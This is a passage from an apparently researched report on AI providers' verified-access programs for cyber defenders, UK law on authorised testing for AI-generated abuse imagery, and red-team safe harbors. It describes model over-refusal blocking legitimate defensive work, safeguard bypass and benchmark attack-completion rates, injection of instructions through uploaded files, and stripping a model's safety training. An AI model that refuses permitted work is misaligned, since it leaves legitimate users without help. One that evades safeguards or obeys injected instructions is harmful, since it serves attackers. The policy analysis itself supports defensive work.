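If someone uses those credentials in a way that breaks the terms and a third party makes a claim over it, the customer must also cover OpenAI's costs. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. Read literally, the clause covers an account takeover, because it refers to "any use" of the credentials, not just use by the customer's staff. A hospital that left an API key in a public file could have to pay OpenAI's costs from claims over an attack the hospital knew nothing about.

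Unlimited liability gives a bank a strong incentive to protect its keys and check on its staff. A five-person security firm may decide not to apply because of it, or may care little because it couldn't pay anyway. An attacker using a front company would ignore it. The clause therefore works best on large, honest organizations, which were probably already the least risky applicants.

Government bodies don't have to accept the clause if the law prohibits it. They face additional restrictions, including a ban on using their access for offensive operations. Their contractors may use that access only for the approved government work.

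### Blocks after approval

Even users who passed the checks have continued to complain about refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI acknowledged that security researchers had encountered "persistent refusals" with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only vetted users could access. In OpenAI's test, that model did not complete about 43% of the advanced requests.

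OpenAI says that even after a user is approved, the system around a model can still stop, slow or reroute a request, and the model can still refuse it. This may happen because the user chose a standard model, or because the request looks like offensive cyber work or is too ambiguous. Users who think OpenAI has blocked clearly defensive work can send support the error message and a description of the task, with secrets removed.

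This is a fair explanation, but OpenAI's earlier wording encouraged people to expect more. In its August announcement, OpenAI said that Blue "removes those guardrails", meaning the system-level ones. On its help page, it now promises only "more precise safeguards" and warns that some blocks may remain. The page doesn't state how often approved users are blocked, so readers can't tell from it whether the complaints describe a few analysts or most of the program's members.

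There is just as little public information on enrollment. In April, OpenAI said it was scaling the program up to "thousands" of verified individuals and "hundreds" of teams. These figures may have been targets rather than counts, and later announcements and help pages don't update them. They also omit how many applicants OpenAI has rejected and how many approved users it has caught misusing the models. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the checks won't prevent all misuse.

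At least once, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and apologized. Those users had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. OpenAI didn't say how many accounts were affected, how long they had had access, or whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed verification.

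## Threat analysts and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's counterpart to Daybreak is the Cyber Verification Program. Until October 2026 it had one level of access, which loosened the cyber safeguards on Claude's Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic kept its most capable models, called Claude Mythos, for organizations in Project Glasswing, a separate effort to find flaws in critical software before attackers do. On October 6 it merged the two programs and created three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on Anthropic's public models "block most cyber work", which is why defenders need the program.

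Under the old rules, Anthropic blocked some uses for everyone and let approved members do the rest of their dual-use work. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes getting approval within a few days, with a warning that writing ransomware was still off limits. Helton thought this limit was closer to a suggestion than a hard control. That is one researcher's experience, but the old rules did put people who read malware and people who build attack tools on a single access level, and the new tiers separate them.

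### What each tier allows

The rules below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for members and applicants, as it stood in early December.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking vulnerabilities | Authorized break-in tests, exploit development, building attack tools | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
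| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work, basic account security | The same, plus stricter security and proof of authorized testing work | Red Team's security rules and more, authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team access can't do |
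| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are running late | None |

An analyst who reverse-engineers malware needs only the Defense tier. Every tier includes the Mythos models, so a higher tier reduces blocking but doesn't provide a stronger model. OpenAI, by contrast, reserves its specialized cyber models for its upper tier.

Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports results for the tiers on CyScenarioBench, which tests a model's ability to carry out multi-stage attacks. The public version's safeguards blocked every trial at the first prompt. The Defense tier blocked 46 of 50 trials. The Red Team tier blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards.

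At the Red Team tier, Anthropic therefore depends on vetting and monitoring as heavily as OpenAI does at Daybreak Red. The four trials that were not blocked at the Defense tier may matter more, because anyone with a paid plan and an ID can apply for that tier. An unblocked attack can still fail, and with only 50 trials, the true rate of unblocked attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. Like OpenAI's test of Blue, this test leaves out the malware analysis that the tier should allow. Anthropic warns members that their approved work may still be blocked, but doesn't say how often.

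### What stays forbidden

Anthropic prohibits six things at every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent

The last of these catches only people who admit what they are doing. Todd reports that at the Red Team tier, Anthropic also blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware, as they happen. A Specialized team testing a power grid can presumably use Claude to look for a way to cut the power, but not to cut it.

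Malware isn't on the list, and Red Team members may build offensive tools. But Anthropic's general usage policy still applies in full, and it forbids creating malware. The policy's exception for authorized security research probably resolves this conflict, but a careful firm would check with Anthropic.

### A bug hunter working alone

A bug hunter who lives on the rewards companies pay for finding flaws in their websites can apply with a subscription to Pro, the cheapest eligible chat plan. The hunter chooses individual verification, shows a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. They then describe their work and how they will use Claude, confirm that they meet the account security rules, and accept the terms.

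Bug bounty hunters don't need an employer, a degree or a certificate to qualify. A public profile on a bug bounty site should help, since Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes the eligible researchers as those with a record of reported vulnerabilities. If Anthropic meets its target, applicants hear back in two days, and on a Pro plan access turns on automatically.

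The process is fast because Anthropic checks little beyond identity. The applicant's description of their work is much like a stated purpose, except that a named person has signed it. An attacker could write the same description, but would have to submit it with their own face and passport or someone else's.

The highest tier open to the bug bounty hunter is Defense. It covers confirming that a vulnerability is real, but developing exploits requires the Red Team tier. This division is awkward for bounty work because companies often want a working demonstration before they pay.

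Anthropic counts independent bug bounty hunting as internal use, so a bounty hunter needs no further permission for it. But if a company hires the hunter to attack its website for a week, the hunter needs Red Team access, which individuals can't get, and a separate approval to serve customers. On the application for that approval, Anthropic asks for the name and title of a company officer.

### A small testing firm without accreditation

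Now take a five-person firm that breaks into clients' networks with their permission. It has to apply for Red Team access from an Enterprise or API account, because Anthropic's Team plan qualifies only for Defense. It gives its legal name, address and registration number. Since it has no accreditation, it also needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
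- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

Anthropic prefers links it can check independently, such as a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The applying firm must also confirm that it uses phishing-resistant logins, company email accounts, devices it controls, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. A firm of five people who work from their own laptops would have to change a lot before it could truthfully confirm all of this.

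A firm needs only one proof if it has a recognized one in its own name. The options include a recent *CVE credit*, where the public catalogue of software flaws names the firm as a finder. So the small firm could skip the longer list by finding a flaw in someone else's software. AI has made this much easier. According to Claims Journal, Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. A firm with Defense access could use Claude to find the flaw that qualifies it for Red Team. The lone hunter could perhaps register a company and do the same, though Anthropic warns that the right documents don't guarantee approval.

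In-house teams at large companies have an advantage in that they can use existing company documents, such as the cybersecurity section of the annual report or an ISO 27001 certificate. They must also name the team's lead, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test, and show evidence of the team's skill.

While the firm waits for Red Team access, Anthropic gives it Defense access if it qualifies. If its application is rejected, it can reapply after seven days. An approved firm can have up to 75 users, counting administrators. If an API account goes over that limit, everyone loses access until the firm is back under it. This firm has only five people, so the limit hardly matters. A bigger problem is that approval covers only tests of the firm's own systems, and its business is testing other people's.

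### Serving customers

Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service or product that a member offers to customers, and it recognizes three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the customer can do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, but never prompt the model or see its raw output | Open, with a target of about a week |
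| Constrained product | Use a tool built on Claude, but not direct the model or see its raw output | Open at the Defense tier only, with data retention on |
| Unconstrained product | Anything else, such as typing prompts | Not available |

The testing firm provides a managed service. If both reviews met their targets, it could start using Claude for clients about three weeks after its first application. A member that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the program.

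These rules determine what a threat analysis company can sell. Suppose a client has a suspicious file. If an analyst at the company examines the file with Claude and writes a report, the company is running a managed service. If the client uploads the file to a website and automatically gets a verdict, the company is selling a constrained product. If the client can then ask follow-up questions, the product is unconstrained and the company can't sell it.

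The middle arrangement is less secure than it looks because a file can contain instructions to the model, which gives a customer who chooses the file some chance of steering the answer. That may be one reason Anthropic took no applications for products in October and now accepts applications for constrained products only with stored data.

A moderation company gets much less from the program, which changes only the cyber safeguards. The safeguards for threats, hatred and self-harm in its clients' posts stay the same. The company could benefit when it scans posts for phishing links or malware, but its staff can't review millions of results, so a managed service wouldn't work. It would need approval for a constrained product and would have to persuade Anthropic that the scanning is defensive security work.

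Companies also have to keep customer traffic apart from their own. On an API account, they can do this with separate workspaces. On the Team plan, approval covers every user in the organization, so Anthropic tells members not to use the plan to serve customers until it has approved the service.

A firm's customers can also count against it in the main application. According to the October version of Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, the company is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because there is a higher risk that they will pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. A fair number of threat analysis firms mainly serve such customers.

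### Stored data, keys and logins

Anthropic generally requires data retention in the program so that it can look for misuse. In April, according to the old application form, *Cyber Use Case*, organizations with zero data retention couldn't join. Later, they could join by setting up a separate workspace with retention on. Now an organization with an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can use zero data retention throughout the program, but only for internal work.

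This restriction is a problem when a client, such as a bank, insists that nobody outside the testing firm keep any record of its weaknesses. Even if the firm has an exemption, that exemption doesn't cover work for the bank, so the firm appears to have no way to use the program for this client. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the stored data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, might solve the problem, but it wasn't generally available in early December.

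Retention also affects which cloud service a member can use. By default, the program requires that people be able to review requests that the automated monitoring flags. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells Claude, doesn't yet support this, so only customers with an exemption can use the program there.

Other rules protect against account takeover, a practical concern because people have already used an early Mythos model without permission. Until December 15, 2026, Defense members may use any kind of multi-factor authentication (a second step after the password) and API keys that expire within seven days. A thief who steals a seven-day key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average, long enough to attack someone.

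From December 15, Defense members need a login method that resists phishing, and Anthropic will no longer accept API keys from them. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, in which a company's own login service confirms a program's identity and Anthropic then issues the program a short-lived credential that works only for limited purposes. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) adds that a person working interactively can sign in through a command instead, so the bug hunter doesn't need to set up a login service just to use Claude from a terminal.

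Neither change helps if an attacker takes over a computer where an analyst is already signed in. The higher tiers partly address this by requiring devices the organization controls, and Specialized adds malware protection on them.

### One model under two names

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable for the public and Mythos for approved users. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic first offered Mythos to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers through Glasswing.

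The pairing lets Anthropic give an analyst more freedom without training a second model, and the analyst keeps the model's full ability in writing, coding and general reasoning. This works only if the filters do most of the blocking, rather than the model's training. The Red Team result on CyScenarioBench suggests that this is true of Claude, but it wasn't true of GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue.

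The drawback is that the public product contains nearly everything the restricted one does. Anyone who gets past Fable's classifiers can use Mythos without verifying their identity. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to make those classifiers broad, but broad classifiers wrongly refuse more legitimate requests, which sends more people to the verification program.

Shortly before the launch, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else yet had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber abilities. It wanted safeguards that were precise as well as strong. Fable 5 could go on sale soon afterward because blocking almost a whole subject is easier than telling attackers from defenders within it.

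### The US government as a reviewer

Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized access together with the US government. An applicant must show that it is authorized to test systems such as flight controls or interbank payments, and explain what it can't do with Red Team access. Anthropic doesn't publish the standard the government applies or a deadline for the review.

A good argument for involving the government is that it knows far more than an AI company about who is allowed to attack a power grid, and it may have intelligence about front companies. But for applicants in other countries, this means a foreign government helps decide whether they can test their own country's infrastructure, possibly after reading about the weak points they want to examine.

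Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier without a new review for current models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported in June that the project was growing from about 50 members to about 200, including hospitals and water companies. Anthropic says most infrastructure operators doing defensive work don't need the Specialized tier, so some Glasswing members probably have more access than they would get if they applied today.

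### The export controls of June 2026

The government's most drastic intervention came on June 12, a few days after Fable 5 went on sale, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*, included Anthropic's foreign employees. It didn't affect older Claude models.

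Americans also lost access, though they could legally have kept it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

The reasons for the order are still partly unclear. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government didn't publish the text. Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that the administration was alarmed by worries about Chinese access to Mythos and by a call from Amazon's chief executive,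 Andy Jassy. Amazon had raised concerns about the security of the two models.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision, arguing that it hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The argument is plausible, since vetted defenders lost Mythos while attackers kept whatever other tools they had. But the signatories wanted the models back for their own work, and nobody has measured the effect on either side.

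Anthropic restored access in stages, starting with Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The Commerce Department ended the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had already put the model he was discussing on sale, and the episode left developers without a settled procedure for getting the next one approved.

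### Researchers outside the United States

Malware analysts in Nairobi and Warsaw lost access to the public model for 19 days, as did analysts in Texas, but access to the restricted model, Mythos 5, differed between Americans and others. According to SiliconANGLE, the Financial Times reported in early June that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access to its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Within two weeks, the order had made Mythos 5 unavailable to their non-American staff, and when the model returned, American organizations got it first.

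The same thing happened in September, without export controls. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it offered the model only to a set of US organizations while it coordinated wider access with the government. tbreak, a technology site in the United Arab Emirates, couldn't confirm that anyone in the country would get it.

The October program is more open. Its published requirements include no nationality test, and Anthropic evidently expects foreign applicants, because it accepts national identity cards, which the United States doesn't issue. But in October Anthropic listed considerations that depend on where an organization operates: the legal environment, the risk that someone will divert the capabilities, and the risk that a government will force the organization to hand over its access. An honest laboratory could fail on the last of these because of its country's laws.

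Nationality is also a poor predictor of who will misuse a model. The June order barred a Canadian who protects an American hospital's network, but it would have let an American criminal with a subscription keep using the model if Anthropic had been able to distinguish users by nationality.

Anthropic would still struggle to establish users' nationality. The program checks the identity of individual members and of the person who applies for an organization, but not of every other user, and a Red Team account can have up to 75 of those. Even for the people it checks, Anthropic accepts a driver's license, which usually doesn't prove citizenship. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need their own controls for establishing nationality. Without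 such controls, another order like the one in June could again shut out everyone.

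## Forensic examiners, child-safety testers and the law on abuse imagery

In 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online and gets it removed, confirmed 17 reports of AI-generated CSAM on a single chatbot website. They later found other chatbot pages that displayed pictures of known victims. In May 2026, the IWF told a government consultation that its analysts couldn't test what images the chatbots would produce on request because this was beyond the charity's legal remit (IWF, 2026).

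A provider could not have fixed this by giving the IWF an account with weaker safeguards, because making or possessing CSAM is a crime and a company can't waive criminal law. Verified access works for malware analysts because the law generally lets them possess malware to study it.

### What happens legally when a test succeeds

Under Britain's Protection of Children Act 1978, it is a crime to make an indecent photograph or *pseudo-photograph* of a child. A pseudo-photograph is an image that looks like a photograph but was made on a computer or by other means, and the ban applies whether or not the child exists.

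If a developer's employee asks the company's new image model for child abuse imagery and the safeguards fail, the employee has made an illegal image and the company possesses it, probably in a log as well as on the employee's screen. Sending it to the colleague who maintains the filter may count as distribution. If the safeguards work, no image exists, but a prosecutor could perhaps still call the request an attempt.

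The law already protects people who can prove that they had to make an abuse image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, therefore overstates the law when it says that creating or possessing CSAM is illegal "in all contexts". A developer could argue that safety testing prevents crime, but the employee who made the image would have to argue this as a defendant, and a court might decide that the image wasn't necessary. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to another peer, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) says more carefully that companies are legally blocked from testing or "face significant legal risk".

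According to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, most companies have therefore relied on indirect and imperfect methods. For example, a developer can check separately whether a model will draw nude adults and whether it will draw children, then guess whether it could combine the two. This shows what the model might be able to do, but not whether the safeguards would stop it.

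### The offences a tester could be protected from

The Crime and Policing Bill already contained a power to authorise tests for CSAM. On November 12, 2025, the government proposed replacing it with a broader power, which is now in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Secretary of State can make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to listed offences. The defence can cover investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and testing whether anyone could use it for that purpose.

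The list for England and Wales covers much more than photographs, and there are similar lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

| Material | Conduct the defence could cover |
|---|---|
| Indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children | Making, showing, distributing, possessing |
| Other prohibited images of children, such as drawings | Possessing |
| AI models built or adapted to produce abuse images | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying |
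| Written advice on abusing children | Possessing |
| Extreme pornography | Possessing |
| Pornography showing strangulation or suffocation | Possessing, publishing |
| Intimate images of adults without consent | Creating fakes, requesting them, sharing real or fake images |
| Obscene articles and indecent messages | Publishing, sending |

The fourth row matters for chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. According to Hanson's letter, the government wanted testers to be able to check whether a model gives advice on grooming, meaning how an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. A tester who gets such advice and saves it may possess an illegal document, even if the model generated no images.

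The list leaves out the offence of sharing an intimate image to cause distress, presumably because no honest tester would need protection for that. A less obvious omission is the new offence of making or supplying a "nudification" tool, which produces fake nude pictures of real people. A tester who retrains an ordinary image model to see how easily it becomes such a tool would have to rely on that offence's own defence for preventing crime. The list also omits terrorism offences, so it doesn't help extremism researchers. The Secretary of State can add offences by regulation.

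### Choosing testers and setting conditions

Ministers decide who can test. In its 2025 announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government said the Technology Secretary and the Home Secretary would designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as testers. AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations".

The Act lets the regulations attach conditions to an authorisation, or lets the minister set them case by case. The minister can also be given powers to change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation and to charge fees that recover the government's costs. A fee that is negligible for a large AI company might be a burden for a charity.

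The Act doesn't specify the conditions. The government promised to consult a group of experts on protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks and looking after the researchers, who may have to view the images they produce. Sensible rules would probably require a computer with no internet connection, a short list of people who may see the results, and a deadline for deleting the images. The deadline is the hardest to get right, because a developer who deletes every image immediately has little left to train a better filter on.

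In the House of Lords on November 27, Hanson said that the regulations could make it a crime to break the conditions. The Act limits the penalty to a fine. Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) also records a promise that both houses of Parliament would have to approve any regulations.

A fine alone would do little to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Losing the defence is a bigger threat to testers. If an authorised tester broke the rules by taking test images home on a laptop, the penalty would depend on whom the regulations protect, which the Act leaves open. If they protect only tests that comply with every condition, the tester would be guilty of ordinary possession and could go to prison. If they protect anyone with an authorisation, the tester might only pay a fine. The strict version would deter carelessness better, but it could also scare off honest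 organisations, because a clerical mistake might make their staff guilty of a sex offence.

An authorisation also doesn't give the tester access to anyone's model. The IWF could download an open-weight model and test it. To test a closed one, it would have to break the provider's rules on purpose, and the provider's monitoring would probably shut down its account. Trained refusals and classifiers usually get in a professional's way, but they don't here, because the tester wants to know whether they work.

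### Should developers have to test?

The Act permits testing but doesn't require it. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the plan but told the BBC that "this cannot be optional". She wanted the law to require developers to use the new provision (*UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, BBC, 2025).

The argument for requiring tests is that companies that volunteer will mostly be those that already take the problem seriously. A developer that suspects its model would fail has a reason not to test it, because a bad result would be evidence that the developer knew about the danger.

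But requiring every developer to test would conflict with the plan to authorise only a few organisations. Many more teams would produce illegal images, more staff would see them, and there would be more chances of a leak. Parliament could avoid this by requiring developers to submit their models to an authorised independent body for testing. That seems better than the current Act or a duty on each company to do its own testing, though the body would need enough staff to keep up with frequent releases.

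Neither version would reach the people who cause much of the problem. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train ordinary models further on abuse images or pictures of a particular child, then sell the results to other offenders. The IWF found one anonymous webpage with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. AISI accepts that checks on the original model can't prevent this by themselves. The safety protocol it published with Thorn, a child-safety organization, also asks sites that host models to look for misuse.

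### A power that nobody seems to have used

The bill became law on April 29, 2026, according to the government's collection page for the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and sections 111 and 112 came into force on June 29. This brought into force only the power to make regulations, which does not itself make testing legal. As of early December 2026, the government doesn't appear to have made any regulations or authorised any testers. Until it does, a developer in London who makes an abuse image to test a filter is in the same legal position as before the Act, and so is the IWF.

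Some delay is understandable, since badly designed conditions could allow the material the law is meant to suppress to leak. Ministers also have to consult the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice on the parts within devolved powers. But the government presented the change as urgent more than a year ago.

The related offence of possessing or supplying an AI model built to produce abuse images isn't in force yet either. The official text of the Act still lists it as a future provision. The offence will carry up to five years in prison.

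### What the Internet Watch Foundation's numbers measure

The government justified the testing power with figures from the IWF. Between January and October 2025, the charity acted on 426 reports of AI-generated CSAM, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. A report refers to a webpage, which may hold one image or thousands.

Over the same period, the number of AI images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560. The government put the doubling in its headline and the fall in the notes at the end. But the content got worse. Category A items, the most severe class in British law, rose from 2,621 to 3,086, which increased their share of the total from 41% to 56%. Images of children under three rose from 5 to 92.

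The factsheet gives 3,443 AI-generated videos for the whole of 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies that the IWF had found only 13 the year before. The percentage means little when the starting number is so small, but thousands of videos are a serious problem.

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. If the second half matches the first, the 2026 total will be about 2.8 times the 2025 total.

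These counts cover only what analysts found and assessed, so they depend on where the analysts looked. The IWF once found 3,512 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in a single month, equal to more than three quarters of the total it recorded for 2025. Finding or missing one such forum could greatly change a year's figure. The counts also don't show which models made the images. If most came from open-weight models that offenders had retrained, testing large commercial models would prevent few such images.

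### How American law differs

In 2002, the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that merely appeared to show a child, partly because making them had harmed no real child. Congress passed narrower rules the next year. Federal law now covers sexual images of real children, images altered to show an identifiable child, computer images that people can't tell apart from photographs of a real child, and obscene images of children, including drawings.

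The US Constitution limits some of these rules. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a possession charge against a man accused of making obscene images of children with an AI model, ruling that the First Amendment protected having such images privately at home. Charges for producing and distributing them survived, and the government appealed. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts American law on AI abuse images with British law, which has no exception for images kept at home or for children who don't exist.

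The Wisconsin decision barely helps American safety testers. Their images are stored on a company's server rather than in a home, and a good image model produces pictures that look real, which puts them in a different legal category. A tester also can't rule out that the face in a picture belongs to a real child whose photographs were in the training data.

Federal law has a defence for someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. It suits a person who comes across an image by accident. A systematic test of a model with weak safeguards would exceed that limit within minutes, and the defence doesn't cover producing the images.

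When Britain proposed its testing power in November 2025, US federal law had nothing comparable. A Senate bill introduced that year, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would have limited the liability of developers who followed approved practices for finding and removing CSAM in their training data. Removing it is useful because a model trained without abuse images is probably worse at generating them, but the bill did not address attempts to get a model to produce such images. A safe harbor from an AI company can't fill this gap, because the company's promise not to sue researchers doesn't prevent prosecutors from charging them.

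### An examiner's authority to hold evidence

Forensic examiners are in a stronger legal position than testers because they work with images that somebody else made, but they still need a defence. British courts have treated copying or downloading a file as "making" an image, so an examiner who makes a working copy of a seized phone commits the offence unless the copy was necessary for investigating a crime or for criminal proceedings. The defence covers private laboratories working for the police and experts hired by the accused, as well as police officers.

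In the United States, investigators usually seize a phone under a warrant. In federal criminal cases, any abuse material must stay in the custody of the government or the court. A defense expert normally has to examine it at a government facility rather than receive a copy.

AI models are becoming evidence too. Suppose police seize a laptop that holds an image model and suspect that the owner trained it on abuse pictures. Once the new British offence starts, the examiner will be allowed to possess the model for the investigation. But to prove what it does, the examiner may have to run it, which makes new illegal images. The examiner could argue that this was necessary, or might avoid running the model by studying the training files and the owner's saved prompts. The testing power could also help, since it covers investigating whether someone adapted a technology to create prohibited material.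 A police laboratory authorised under that power would be in a much stronger legal position than one that has to defend each image as necessary.

### Why seized images stay out of the cloud

An examiner who uploads pictures from a seized phone for a commercial model to sort creates another copy on a company's servers, possibly in another country, and may let the company's staff see them. The examiner would find it hard to convince a court that the upload was necessary when software in the laboratory could do the sorting. In a US federal case, the upload would also take the images out of the government's custody.

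The provider's own systems would probably react as well. Hash-matching could flag known abuse images, and American law requires online providers to report apparent CSAM they become aware of. The examiner could lose the account and be named in a report that reaches the police. Zero data retention wouldn't prevent this, because the provider still receives the file before it is deleted.

Laws on abuse imagery usually do not cover written messages, even a chat in which two people discuss abusing a child, so an examiner could export the text without the pictures. Exceptions include a message that amounts to a manual for abusers. The remaining obstacles are the victim's privacy, the security of the investigation and the provider's rules on law enforcement, which require prior approval at OpenAI and are unclear at Anthropic.

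The model might also refuse. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec bans sexual content involving minors. Read strictly, that ban covers even translating or summarizing the messages an examiner most needs to understand. The verification programs for cyber defenders and biologists don't help, because they loosen safeguards only for work in those fields.

### Tools that run in the laboratory

The simplest local tool is a database of known files. British police use the Child Abuse Image Database, which holds millions of files from earlier investigations. Software can scan a phone for matches in about 15 seconds without downloading its contents, and the officer sees an alert but not the picture. The Home Office tried this at the border with travelers who consented to a search. Of 44 devices, 70% produced useful intelligence, and a third of that, from roughly ten devices, concerned child protection.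 Officers presumably didn't choose travelers at random, so the rate for ordinary passengers would be far lower.

A matching tool can't recognize a picture that nobody has added to its database. This was already a problem with newly filmed abuse, and AI makes it worse because an offender can produce thousands of pictures that no police force has seen. The examiner then has to work out which of them show a real child who may still be in danger.

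Forensic programs such as Magnet Axiom and Griffeye Analyze address part of this problem. They run on the laboratory's own computers and include classifiers that flag unfamiliar pictures or, in Axiom's case, suspicious chats for a person to review. An examiner who wants translations or summaries can also run an open-weight language model, including a downloadable moderation model, on a machine with no internet connection.

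A local model also has an advantage in court because the laboratory can keep the exact files it used, so an expert for the accused can run the same messages through the same model a year later. A cloud provider may have changed or withdrawn its model by then. However, a local model is usually weaker than the best commercial ones and may still refuse some requests because of its safety training. An examiner could use a copy with that training removed, but would first have to check that removing it hadn't made the model less accurate.

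### Refusals and silent misses

Newer models refused roughly 1% to 4% of the time when labeling harmful content. An examiner might face a roughly similar rate, though conversations about child abuse would probably trigger more refusals.

If a phone holds 20,000 messages, of which 40 concern the crime, a model that refuses 4% of the messages would leave 800 unsorted, quite possibly including most of the 40. This is annoying but manageable, because the examiner knows which messages the model refused and can read them in an afternoon. The refusals become dangerous only if the software records them as "not relevant".

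Ordinary mistakes are harder to catch than refusals. Suppose an examiner has about 20,000 messages, 40 of them relevant, and uses a model that never refuses, finds 90% of the relevant messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The examiner gets about 1,030 flagged messages, including 36 relevant ones. The other four are among nearly 19,000 messages that the model marked as harmless, and one of those four could identify the victim. A laboratory choosing a model should therefore use old cases with known answers to test how many relevant messages it misses before considering how often it refuses.

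## Red-team agreements and safe harbors

A forensic laboratory can test a downloaded model on old cases without anyone's permission. Testing a closed model such as Claude or ChatGPT is harder, because the tester has to send it requests that the provider's rules forbid. A *red team* is a group that plays the attacker to find flaws before real attackers do. Under a red-team agreement, outsiders can do this with the provider's permission, and they usually get something ordinary customers can't, such as an unreleased model, a filter still in development or the company's internal test results.

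In return, the outsiders accept limits on what they examine and reveal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually full terms for one such deal. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026. Its staff can study a handful of models and read their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out an answer. At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce can't publish any results about it. If Transluce found that this model deceives people more than the released ones do, the finding would go only to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not to the public.

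A safe harbor requires no invitation, because it covers anyone who follows the company's published rules for research.

### The 2024 proposal

In 2023 the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, called on governments to extend legal protection to independent AI red teaming. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) built on such calls and asked companies to make two voluntary promises.

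In a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers. American law gives it at least two possible grounds for suing: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorized access to computers, and a section of copyright law that bans getting around technical protections. The company would waive both, along with any terms of service that forbid the research.

Under the technical promise, the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts and restores any account it suspends by mistake. This protection matters because a suspension can end a project overnight, while lawsuits, though frightening, are rare.

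Researchers would in turn have to test only the systems covered by the policy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop testing, report it and delete their copies.

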